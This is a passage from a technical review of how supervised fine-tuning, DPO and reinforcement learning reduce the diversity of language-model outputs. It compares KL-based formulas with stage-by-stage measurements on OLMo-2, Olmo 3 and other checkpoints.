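GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The forward-KL version of MARA did best on held-out reward and on the number of distinct kinds of answer. The reverse-KL version produced more kinds of answer than RLOO, by about one standard error. Every trained model had a lower embedding distance than the starting model, so by that metric MARA reduced the spread and recovered none of what earlier training had removed.

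MARA also worked with a model that designs drug molecules. MARA found 1,796 unique molecules above the stricter reward threshold on one task and 1,235 on another, compared with 1,614 and 1,098 for the existing method. Measures of structural diversity were mostly similar for the two methods.

Other methods favor rare answers more directly. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the view that responses with the same reward should be equally likely. They note that raising β has a drawback, because it also holds the model close to a less well-aligned reference. Their method instead changes the preference pairs, using the most unusual of the good responses as the preferred one and the least unusual of the bad responses as the rejected one. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person, and every validly formatted answer got the same reward.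 The starting model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Training it to prefer rare valid answers over common valid ones raised the share of unique attributes by up to 30%. The trained model's answers were therefore more varied than those of its starting checkpoint, although nobody compared them with the pretrained model's.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Adding a KL penalty pulls the policy partway back to the reference. *MaD-RL* (2026) trains toward a target distribution that the developer specifies, which could restore any spread the developer can write down in advance.

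### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues approach the problem through disagreement among labelers. Suppose a fraction p of them prefer y to y′. The reward model then learns a reward difference of log[p/(1 − p)], and the optimum satisfies

π*(y)/π*(y′) = ref(y)/ref(y′) · [ p/(1 − p) ]^(1/β).

This restates the two-outcome proposition in terms of odds. Typical values of β are 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. If the population splits 80–20, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives both choices equal probability, the trained model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

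Soft Preference Learning, with its separate weights for the two parts of the KL penalty, maximizes

E_π[ r ] + α·H(π) + β·E_π[ log ref ].

Here α is the weight on entropy, and setting α = β gives the ordinary objective. The optimum is proportional to

ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

This is the ordinary optimum with every probability raised to the power β/α and the results rescaled. It works like a sampling temperature of α/β applied to whole responses, so it never changes which responses are likelier than others. Token-level temperature acts on one token at a time and soon produces nonsense words. The whole-response version also has a DPO-style loss, so training does not require reinforcement learning.

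Soft Preference Learning can recover some lost spread. For two equally good answers, the inherited ratio of 42 to 1 falls to 22 to 1 at α/β = 1.2, 6.5 to 1 at α/β = 2, and 1.4 to 1 at α/β = 11. It reaches 1 to 1 only in the limit where the reference has no influence. The formula raises the probability of answers that SFT made rare, but also of answers that were already rare in b, perhaps for good reason. The method flattens s, which moves the model back toward b only to the extent that b is a flatter version of s.

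Slocum and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences about chat responses, with β = 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three quality metrics with each of three diversity metrics. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine pairs. Compared with DPO using several methods of filtering out unlikely tokens, it was best on six. Quality still declined as α rose.

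They then tested whether variety helps with mathematics problems when a model gets many attempts. This time the reference was a Mistral-7B model after SFT on chat data. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts:

| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
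| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

The gains appear only on hard problems and depend on the setting. An α/β of 1.2 was best on hard MATH problems but worse than plain DPO on hard GSM8K problems. With a single attempt at easy GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 34% to 24% at α/β = 1.1. When the researchers also filtered out unlikely tokens, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

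On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence predicted its accuracy less well after DPO than after SFT. With higher values of α/β, the tuned model's confidence predicted accuracy better than that of its SFT reference. None of these experiments included the pretrained model, so they don't show how much of its spread the method restores.

### Training that stops before the optimum

These formulas all describe the end point of training, but developers stop well before it. Stopping early changes little in one idealized case, where training starts from the reference and each answer's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the penalty, plus a shift common to all answers. After time t, the policy is exactly the optimum for a larger penalty strength, β/(1 − e^(−βt)). Two answers with equal reward keep the reference's ratio throughout, so stopping early does not restore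 lost spread either.

Real training can do worse than the optimum, which keeps the starting model's ratio between equally good answers. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the average update to that score is proportional to how often the policy samples the answer. Of two equally good answers, the more common one's score therefore rises more, and the ratio between them grows for as long as there are worse answers to take probability from. The KL penalty eventually reverses this, but when β is small the reversal can take longer than the training run. This could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs collapsed to a single number instead of keeping the starting model's ratio. Any run that settled on 2 had reversed that ratio, which the optimum never does at equal reward.

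A narrow reference can also make learning harder. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) compares reference policies with the same average behavior but different variances, in an experiment outside language modeling. As the variance approached zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns fell. A language model's probabilities behave differently from the continuous distributions in that experiment, so the result suggests at most a similar risk in preference tuning.

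## How much spread released models lose at each training stage

If preference tuning inherits the narrowness of the SFT model, it matters how narrow SFT models are in practice. Measuring this requires checkpoints from each stage of training, but most releases, including Llama 3, leave out the intermediate ones, as Yang and colleagues point out. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the model families OLMo-2 and Olmo 3, whose base models, SFT models and later checkpoints were all published by the Allen Institute for AI. In most of these pipelines SFT removed more spread than DPO did, but the split varies a lot with the training data and the task, and in one 13-billion-parameter model DPO removed more.

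### One base model and two SFT datasets

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B that all descend from the same base model. Two lines, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Think's SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, all written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For Instruct, the developers used about 2.2 million SFT examples without reasoning traces, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

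The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from news summaries and school mathematics to short stories and questions about contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts. For the Think models, they deleted the reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main metric was sentence-embedding distance, which averaged 0.32 for the base model. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks:

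| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, the final model has lost 62% of the base model's embedding distance. Its responses are about as varied as the SFT model's, so a researcher who compared only those two checkpoints would wrongly conclude that training had preserved variety.

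The 38-point SFT loss in the Instruct line is the net effect of two rounds of SFT, because Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT model rather than the base model. The first round reduced the spread by 62 points and the second restored 24. Fine-tuning on broader data can evidently increase a model's spread after earlier fine-tuning has reduced it, but it did not do so on every set of prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the second round raised the embedding distance from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, it lowered the distance from 0.160 to 0.129.

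Karouzos and colleagues argue that the composition of the SFT data largely determines where the loss occurs, and they advise developers who value variety not to rely on one or two teacher models. The results fit this explanation but do not rule out others. The two datasets differ in format and subject matter as well as in number of sources, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the recovery may be a general effect of retraining a collapsed model. A cleaner test would start both SFT runs from the base model and vary only the number of teachers.

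Although the reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty, it changed average spread by only 4 or 5 points. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct line's spread by 37 points.

Sampling settings explain little of the overall loss. The researchers used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, while the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At its recommended settings, the base model had an average embedding distance of 0.368 instead of 0.323, a small difference compared with a 62% loss.

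Response format is another possible explanation, since a model that reasons at length before answering might settle on the same answer more often. To test this, the researchers made the Think models answer directly by inserting an empty reasoning block. The distance rose only slightly or fell on mathematics, code and open-ended requests, but the final Think model's distance roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, against 0.353 for the base model, and the other two tasks used news datasets. The researchers' conclusion that removing the reasoning did not restore diversity on any task is therefore consistent with the results for mathematics, code and open-ended requests, but not for summarization.

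Much of that recovered distance may come from bad summaries. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, an AI judge preferred the Think model's summaries to human-written references 97.8% of the time with reasoning but 49.6% without it. Still, the format seems to account for part of the narrowing in summarization.

### How the split varies by task

The averages for the Instruct line conceal large differences between tasks. The next table shows embedding distances for eight of the 15. The last column gives SFT's share of the loss between the base model and the DPO model:

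| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO | SFT's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 97% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 95% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 84% |
| Instructions (Alpaca) | 0.319 | 0.170 | 0.120 | 75% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 46% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 27% |
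| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 | 0.132 | 0.071 | 19% |
| Predicting program output (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 0.218 | 0.068 | 12% |

SFT's share of the lost spread ranges from 12% to 97% across tasks, with the same checkpoints and the same metric. Someone who studied only one task could therefore attribute most of the loss to either stage. On GSM8K, DPO increased the distance from 0.105 to 0.141. For stories and general requests, where users are perhaps most likely to want variety, SFT caused most of the loss.

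Other metrics applied to the same responses divide the loss between stages in similar proportions but differ widely on its total size. The Vendi score averages 3.4 for the base model, 2.3 after Instruct's SFT stage and 1.8 after DPO, so SFT accounts for about 69% of the loss by this metric and 62% by embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues also measured logical diversity, using a classifier to judge whether pairs of responses support or contradict each other. Averaged over the 12 non-code tasks, the final Think model lost only 9% of this diversity and the final Instruct model 16%.

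On some tasks, the score for distinct phrases rose while embedding distance fell. For stories, the Think line's phrase score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The researchers conclude that the tuned models express nearly the same content in more varied words. This may be only part of the reason. Base models often repeat themselves in long passages, and because the score pools phrases from all 16 responses, that repetition would lower it even if the 16 stories had little in common.

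### Reinforcement learning without SFT

RL-Zero is the closest the Olmo 3 release comes to a pipeline without an SFT stage. The six RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's embedding distance on average, which at first sight suggests that most of the narrowing is avoidable. The reward made some difference. A model trained to satisfy checkable formatting instructions kept 99%, while one trained on code tests kept 88%.

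The RL-Zero models were far less accurate, however. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, or instructions followed, on the first attempt:

| Task | Base | RL-Zero models | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56 | 50–61 | 93 | 80 |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 45 | 46–60 | 79 | 82 |
| HumanEval (code) | 2 | 1–3, and 67 for one model | 88 | 81 |

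On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models lost reliability rather than underlying ability. Given 16 attempts at each problem, they solved 94–97% at least once, about the same as the Think and Instruct models, but a single attempt was wrong about 40% of the time.

These accuracy figures also weaken the case that SFT caused the narrowing in the other two lines. The RL-Zero models may have kept the base model's spread mainly because training hardly changed them. An AI judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's, preferring them 49% to 55% of the time. A fairer comparison would use an RL-Zero model as capable as Think, but the release does not contain one.

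Where RL-Zero changed behavior more, it sometimes narrowed the model substantially. On the Alpaca instructions, three of the six models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's embedding distance. One of the three, trained on a general mix of rewards, was the only RL-Zero model that the judge clearly preferred to the base model on those instructions, in 77% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning can evidently remove much of the spread without SFT. But the rewards came mostly from automatic checks rather than human preferences, so these results don't show what would happen if developers applied preference tuning directly to a base model.

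### Counting next tokens

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens at an average step. They used checkpoints from a pipeline released by two open-source projects, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, and sampled 50 stories for each prompt in a creative-writing dataset. The branching factor was 4.05 for the base model and 2.35 after SFT. Further training with either DPO or PPO lowered it to 2.17.

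By this count SFT caused 90% of the loss. The further drop from 2.35 to 2.17 during preference tuning is small per token but compounds over a long response. Taking logarithms gives an entropy of 1.40 nats per token for the base model, 0.85 for the SFT model and 0.77 after preference tuning. Over a 100-token passage, SFT removes about 54 nats and preference tuning another 8. Those 8 nats reduce the effective number of passages by a factor of about 3,000.

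DPO and PPO lowered the branching factor by the same amount from the same SFT model, although the two methods work quite differently. An iterative version of DPO kept somewhat more of the spread. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because iterative DPO keeps updating the reference model and gathering preferences on the model's latest responses, but they did not test this explanation separately.

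On the same story-writing task, SFT caused most of the loss in branching factor in the 7B OLMo-2 model, while DPO caused most of it in the 13B model. In the 7B model, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, SFT lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. If these percentages are all fractions of the base model's value, SFT accounts for 67% of the combined loss in the 7B model and 37% in the 13B model. If the DPO percentages are instead fractions of the SFT model's value, SFT's shares are 78% and 41%.

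Two models are too few to show that larger models lose less spread during SFT. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to some combination of scale and training recipe.

### A second measurement of OLMo-2 7B

OLMo-2 7B is useful for comparing metrics, because Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured the same pipeline in another way. Their idea is that if a model's responses are varied, reading some of them should not make the next one much easier to predict. They used a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, to do the predicting:

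1. Give Qwen the prompt and ten responses in a row, and record how many bits per byte of text it needs to predict the last response. Average this over 25 random orderings to get a.
2. Give Qwen each response on its own, and let h be the average number of bits per byte it needs.
3. Multiply a by a coherence score, C = 2^(−h), to get the diversity score D = C × a.

Ten paraphrases of one answer give a low a, because Qwen can predict the last from the other nine. Random characters give a high a, because Qwen can't predict them, but their C is close to zero. The method needs no embedding model. Khoriaty and colleagues tested it on sets of human-written responses with known high or low diversity. On its best task, it sorted 85% of the sets correctly, compared with 90% for sentence embeddings.

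For OLMo-2 7B, they used 200 AlpacaEval prompts, which are general instructions, and 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many good answers. They sampled ten responses of up to 100 tokens from each checkpoint at temperature 1.0. They cut all responses to a given prompt to the same length, because longer texts are easier to predict per byte, and discarded prompts where that length was below 50 bytes. This left 150 AlpacaEval prompts and 39 NoveltyBench prompts.

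| Checkpoint | D on AlpacaEval prompts | D on NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for 78% of the loss of spread between the base model and the DPO model on AlpacaEval prompts and 66% on NoveltyBench prompts. These shares fall slightly, to 76% and 63%, when the comparison extends to the final checkpoint. The branching factor gave 67% or 78% for the same model. This agreement is reassuring because the two metrics are very different and the prompts also differed.

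Discarding 61 of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts could have distorted the results, because very short responses were more common at some stages than at others. To check, the researchers also scored the full responses to all 300 prompts, and D again fell at every stage.

In at least one rendering of the paper's results, the p-value for SFT against DPO on AlpacaEval prompts reads 1.0, most likely because an exponent is missing. A p-value of 1.0 would mean no evidence of a difference, but Khoriaty and colleagues call all three planned comparisons significant, and the other numbers support this. The average drop of 0.044 is 0.675 standard deviations of the differences between prompts, which over 150 prompts gives a t-statistic of about 8.3. For the full responses, they report p-values below 10⁻¹³ for all three comparisons.

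A more important limitation is that D has a ceiling. If the responses have nothing in common, the other nine don't help predict any one of them, so a equals h and D becomes h × 2^(−h). This expression peaks at about 0.53, when h is about 1.44 bits per byte. The base model already scores 0.481, so a base model with far more varied responses would score little higher. D therefore probably understates how much spread SFT removed relative to DPO.

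The prompt format also differed between models, with the base model receiving bare text and the later checkpoints receiving the same text in a chat template. Some of the base model's variety may therefore come from continuing the prompt as different kinds of document rather than answering it in different ways.

### SFT on its own in six models

The OLMo results might reflect one developer's practices. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) measured the responses of models from six families before and after fine-tuning them on the same data, about 52,000 instructions and responses from the Alpaca dataset. Training was light by commercial standards, with a single pass over the data that updated only a small set of added weights.

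They sampled endings for 100 short stories and responses to 129 brief questions, then calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases the responses to one prompt share. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means less variety.

| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after SFT | Questions, before SFT | Questions, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
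| OLMo-2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |

For five of the six models, the overlap between stories roughly doubled or more, and the overlap between answers to questions rose 2.6 to 4.3 times. Quality also improved, with an AI judge's average story ratings rising from 2.9–3.9 out of 5 before SFT to 3.7–4.8 afterwards. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the reduced variety to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining. They found that SFT loss functions designed to counter these problems preserved more variety, which supports this explanation.

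Qwen3 8B is the exception, because its stories became slightly more varied after SFT. But the Qwen3 checkpoint that Klypa and Cherednichenko started from had already been through post-training, and it attempted step-by-step reasoning even without an instruction template. It therefore began with about twice as much overlap as the other models. Measured from that checkpoint, SFT appears not to reduce the variety of stories, which illustrates the problem with using the SFT model as a baseline. Klypa and Cherednichenko recommend that studies of SFT start from models without earlier alignment training.

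The scores after SFT are also similar across models. On stories, the six models started between 9.3 and 24.9 and ended between 22.3 and 24.8. On questions, all but Pythia ended between 44.5 and 46.6. This suggests that the variety of the responses after SFT, at least in wording, depended more on the fine-tuning data than on the starting model.

### Why SFT's share differs between studies

DPO is the last stage that all the multi-stage pipelines have in common, so it makes a convenient end point for comparison. SFT's share of the loss between the base model and the DPO model is as follows:

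| Pipeline | Metric | Prompts | SFT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Embedding distance | 15 tasks | 94% |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF | Branching factor | Stories | 90% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Conditional surprise (D) | AlpacaEval | 78% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor | Stories | 67% or 78% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Conditional surprise (D) | NoveltyBench | 66% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Embedding distance | 15 tasks | 62% |
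| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor | Stories | 37% or 41% |

According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier studies attributed the loss of spread to different stages: DPO in narrative writing, the reward step in creative tasks, and SFT in reasoning. The range in the table suggests that all of these findings could be right for the pipelines and tasks studied.

The SFT data probably explain much of the variation. Think and Instruct have the same architecture, pretraining and sequence of stages, yet SFT's share is 94% in one and 62% in the other. Data may also help to explain the low figure for OLMo-2 13B. The developers' SFT stage lowered its branching factor by only 14.9%, but when Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, the overlap between its stories doubled. The two metrics have different scales, so this is only weak evidence that a 13B model can narrow considerably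 during SFT on some datasets.

The order of the stages also matters, because SFT comes first and DPO can remove only what is left. DPO removed 4 of the remaining 38 points in the Think line, about a tenth, and 23 of the remaining 62 in the Instruct line, more than a third. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model is narrow, both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair tend to be close to its usual answer, so DPO has little to change. After DPO, the two lines retained similar shares of the base model's distance, 34% for Think and 39% for Instruct.

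A large share for SFT therefore does not mean that DPO is harmless. If a developer switched to broader SFT data, DPO might remove the extra variety, as it largely did in the Instruct line. Because the shares come from a particular sequence of training runs, they can't be used to predict how much spread would survive if the developer left out one stage.

The choice of metric seems to affect the size of the loss more than how it divides among training stages. Each stage's share is similar under embedding distance and the Vendi score for Olmo 3, and under the branching factor and conditional surprise for OLMo-2 7B. Model size could have an effect, but the only direct comparison, between the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, covers one task and may also reflect differences in the training recipe.

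### What lost spread implies about KL

These stage-by-stage measurements of spread show that SFT models are often much narrower than their base models, but they do not give values for KL(s‖b) or KL(π‖b).

The branching-factor results come closest to measuring KL(s‖b) because they are based on entropy. In the RLHFlow pipeline, the SFT model has about 54 nats less entropy than the base model per 100 tokens. KL(s‖b) would equal this loss only if the base model assigned the SFT model's stories the same probability, on average, as its own. The 54-nat figure is also approximate, since Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens when sampling. The conditional-surprise scores can't be used to calculate the divergence because their probabilities come from Qwen, not OLMo-2's own base model.

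KL divergence should not be difficult to measure directly, since the OLMo-2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints are public and the models within each pipeline can score one another's responses. Researchers could then compare the KL values with the loss of spread in the same checkpoints, to see whether a pipeline like Think, where almost all the narrowing happened during SFT, also has a small KL(π‖s) and a large KL(π‖b).

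## What distance from the base model measures and where it misleads

Measuring from the base model b puts every later checkpoint on one scale, but b is an odd standard because it often answers wrongly and may not answer a bare question at all. Some of the distance between b and the preference-tuned model π therefore comes from correcting these faults, and some of the lost variety in outputs was not useful.

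### Variety that came from mistakes

There are usually more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right, so a model that becomes more accurate tends to become less varied. On six tasks where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the lost variety this explains. They calculated the embedding distance among all 16 responses to each prompt, then among only the correct responses when there were at least two. If tuning had only removed mistakes, the distance among correct responses would not have fallen.

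They report that 83.4% of the loss persists among correct answers on IFEval, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (short programming exercises) and less than 10% on HumanEval. The distances in their appendix allow a check. For the final Instruct model they work out as follows:

| Task | Distance lost, all responses | Distance lost, correct responses | Share that persists | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
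| IFEval | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH algebra | 0.089 | 0.062 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% | 38% |
| MATH geometry | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60% | 57–64% |
| HumanEval | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% | under 10% |

Most rows roughly agree, except MBPP, where the figure for the final Think model is 65%. Since 38% is exactly 100% minus 62%, the reported figure is probably the share due to errors, mislabeled. If so, most of the loss persists among correct answers on five of the six tasks.

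HumanEval is the exception, but the evidence is thin. The base model passed the tests on 1.6% of attempts, or about 42 correct programs across 23 of the 164 problems. It passed 24% of the time on MBPP, so its HumanEval score may partly reflect output format rather than programming ability. The correct-only comparison also covers different problems for different models. For the base model, it includes only problems solved at least twice, which are probably the easier ones. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, the comparison understates the narrowing.

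Variety among answers can be useful even when only one final answer counts, as in majority voting, where a model answers 16 times and the most common answer wins. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4% but the final Think model's by only 0.4 points, mainly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. It is more informative to compare models of equal accuracy. On algebra, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49% of problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the variety of the correct answers, but voting helps most when the wrong answers differ from one another, which is a different kind of variety.

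Stories have no correct answer to filter by. An AI judge preferred both final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, while the embedding distance between stories fell by 63%. The effective number of dissimilar stories among 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge compares one story from each model, so its preferences don't reflect how closely the other 15 follow the same pattern. Tuning could easily have improved the individual stories while making them less varied. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values, the final models' embedding distance was 78% lower than the base model's, and they won 91–94% of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues caution that AI judges have known limitations on such tasks, but the quality gains are too large to dismiss.

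### How much KL accuracy accounts for

KL(π‖b) splits by correctness too. For one prompt, let π(A) and b(A) be the probabilities that the two models answer correctly, and π(W) and b(W) the probabilities that they answer wrongly. Write π_A for the distribution of π's responses given that they are correct, and similarly for the others. Then

KL(π‖b) = π(A)·log[ π(A)/b(A) ] + π(W)·log[ π(W)/b(W) ]

+ π(A)·KL(π_A‖b_A) + π(W)·KL(π_W‖b_W).

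The top line depends only on how often each model is right, while the bottom line measures changes within the correct answers and within the wrong ones.

On GSM8K, b solves 56% of problems on average and π solves 93%. For a problem with those success rates, the change in accuracy contributes 0.34 nats to the KL. At the HumanEval averages of 1.6% and 88%, it contributes 3.3 nats. It can contribute more on individual problems, such as 6.9 nats when one success in 1,000 attempts becomes certain success. But a response of several hundred tokens can have a KL in the tens of nats, so better accuracy will rarely explain much of it. Removing errors can therefore account for most of the lost embedding distance on a task but only a small part of the KL from the base model.

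### Templates, prompts and stop tokens

Format can have a much larger effect on KL. A tuned model receives each question inside a chat template, with special tokens marking whose turn it is. A base model may have been trained on few or no examples of these tokens, so its probabilities after them mean little. Yang and colleagues applied chat templates only to the tuned models, which is sensible for collecting samples. But to calculate KL(π‖b), researchers must also score π's responses under b, and they have to decide what text to put before each response.

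A bare question is a poor choice of prompt. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, report that base models tend to repeat the question, invent further questions, add background, or answer incoherently or unhelpfully. These continuations take probability away from proper answers. If b answers the question in only one continuation out of ten, the log ratio of π to b is 2.3 nats higher for every answer, even if b's answers have exactly the same distribution as π's.

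Prompting can remove much of this problem. Lin and colleagues found that a simple Markdown template that marks where the question and answer begin and end consistently got base models to respond. Their own method, URIAL, adds a system prompt and three fixed examples written in the style of an assistant. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or surpassed their tuned versions in ratings of response quality.

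Let b_c be the base model with such a prompt. The identity that separated the SFT model's contribution works here too:

KL(π‖b) = KL(π‖b_c) + E_π[ log(b_c/b) ].

E_π[log(b_c/b)] is the part of the distance that a prompt removes without any training. The examples in the prompt influence both format and content, so splitting the distance into this part and the remainder does not separate the two. Three examples that all answer with numbered lists make lists more likely, and perhaps also the kinds of answer that suit a list. Using several sets of examples would show how much the result depends on the choice of examples.

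The end of the response needs separate treatment because a tuned model finishes with a stop token, whereas a base model may continue with another question or a new paragraph. If π stops with near certainty at a point where b gives the stop token a probability of one in a million, that single token adds 13.8 nats to the divergence. Two models that write identical answers could therefore have a large measured divergence because only one of them reliably stops at the end.

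The template can also affect how varied the tuned model's outputs are. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes a collapse in diversity to chat templates. Sampling the tuned model with and without its template would help separate this effect from the effect of training.

### A few positions can carry most of the change

The KL of a response is the sum of the KL at each position, and a few positions can contribute most of it. Suppose the models differ by 0.01 nats at 480 positions and by 3 nats at the other 20. The total is 64.8 nats, and 4% of the positions contribute 93% of it.

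Lin and colleagues found this kind of uneven pattern in 2023. They generated responses to 1,000 instructions with Llama-2-7B-chat, always choosing the most likely token, and checked how the base model ranked each token in the same context. The base model also ranked 77.7% of the tokens first, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of lists, along with words used in refusals and safety warnings. The KL at each position was largest early in the response and fell as the response went on. Two models trained with SFT alone showed similarly few changes in rank.

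We can infer little about spread from these findings, because a token can keep its rank while the alternatives lose almost all their probability. If b gives its most likely token a probability of 30% and the tuned model gives the same token 99%, the rank is unchanged, but nearly all the variety at that position is gone and the KL there is at least 1.1 nats.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, instead compares the whole next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team generated 32 responses to each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and compared the trained and base models at every position. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO, a method without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% under SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe.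 Differences were largest on average at the start of a response and rose slightly near the end, which the team links to answer formatting and stopping.

The team then swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses gradually recovered the gains in accuracy. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's lowered accuracy to the base level. At least some of the sparse changes must therefore affect the reasoning as well as the style.

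SFT on the same base model changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did and raised the divergence throughout the response. It also left the next-token distribution much more concentrated at the positions that changed most. This fits the evidence from released models that SFT often removes more spread than later stages do. But the reinforcement learning here started directly from the base model and used checkable rewards, so preference tuning may not produce such sparse changes.

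The team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. KL has no upper limit. If π always chooses a token to which b gives a probability of one in a million, that token adds 13.8 nats to KL(π‖b) but at most 0.69 to the team's measure. KL could therefore be even more concentrated in a few positions than the Jensen–Shannon divergence they measured.

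A loss of diversity can also be concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose the first word of a 500-token response determines which of eight kinds of answer follows, all equally likely under b, and π always picks the same word but otherwise writes exactly as b would. KL(π‖b) is log 8, or 2.08 nats, which averages only 0.004 nats per token even though seven of the eight kinds of answer have disappeared. Divergence can also be large without any loss of diversity. If b opens one in 10,000 responses with "Sure!" and π opens every response with it, the opening alone contributes 9.2 nats, even if every kind of answer remains as common as before.

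### Nudging a base model

A few words from a tuned model can substantially raise a base model's benchmark scores. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used a large base model to write responses, but had a small tuned model supply a word whenever the probability of the base model's likeliest token fell below a threshold. The tuned model supplied about 10% of the tokens and also determined when each response ended. Across 11 benchmarks, Llama 2 70B averaged 33.8% with ordinary instructions, 57.9% with nudges from the 7B chat model, and 56.7% after its own full tuning. The 7B chat model alone averaged 42.5%. Much of the difference between the large base model and its tuned version evidently did not come from a lack of knowledge.

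The threshold works because base models are uncertain at the positions where tuning changes the answer. For Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, the base model's top token had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the tuned model chose a token outside the base model's top three. Many of the positions that tuning changes are therefore ones where the base model had several plausible next tokens, so tuning could reduce variety there.

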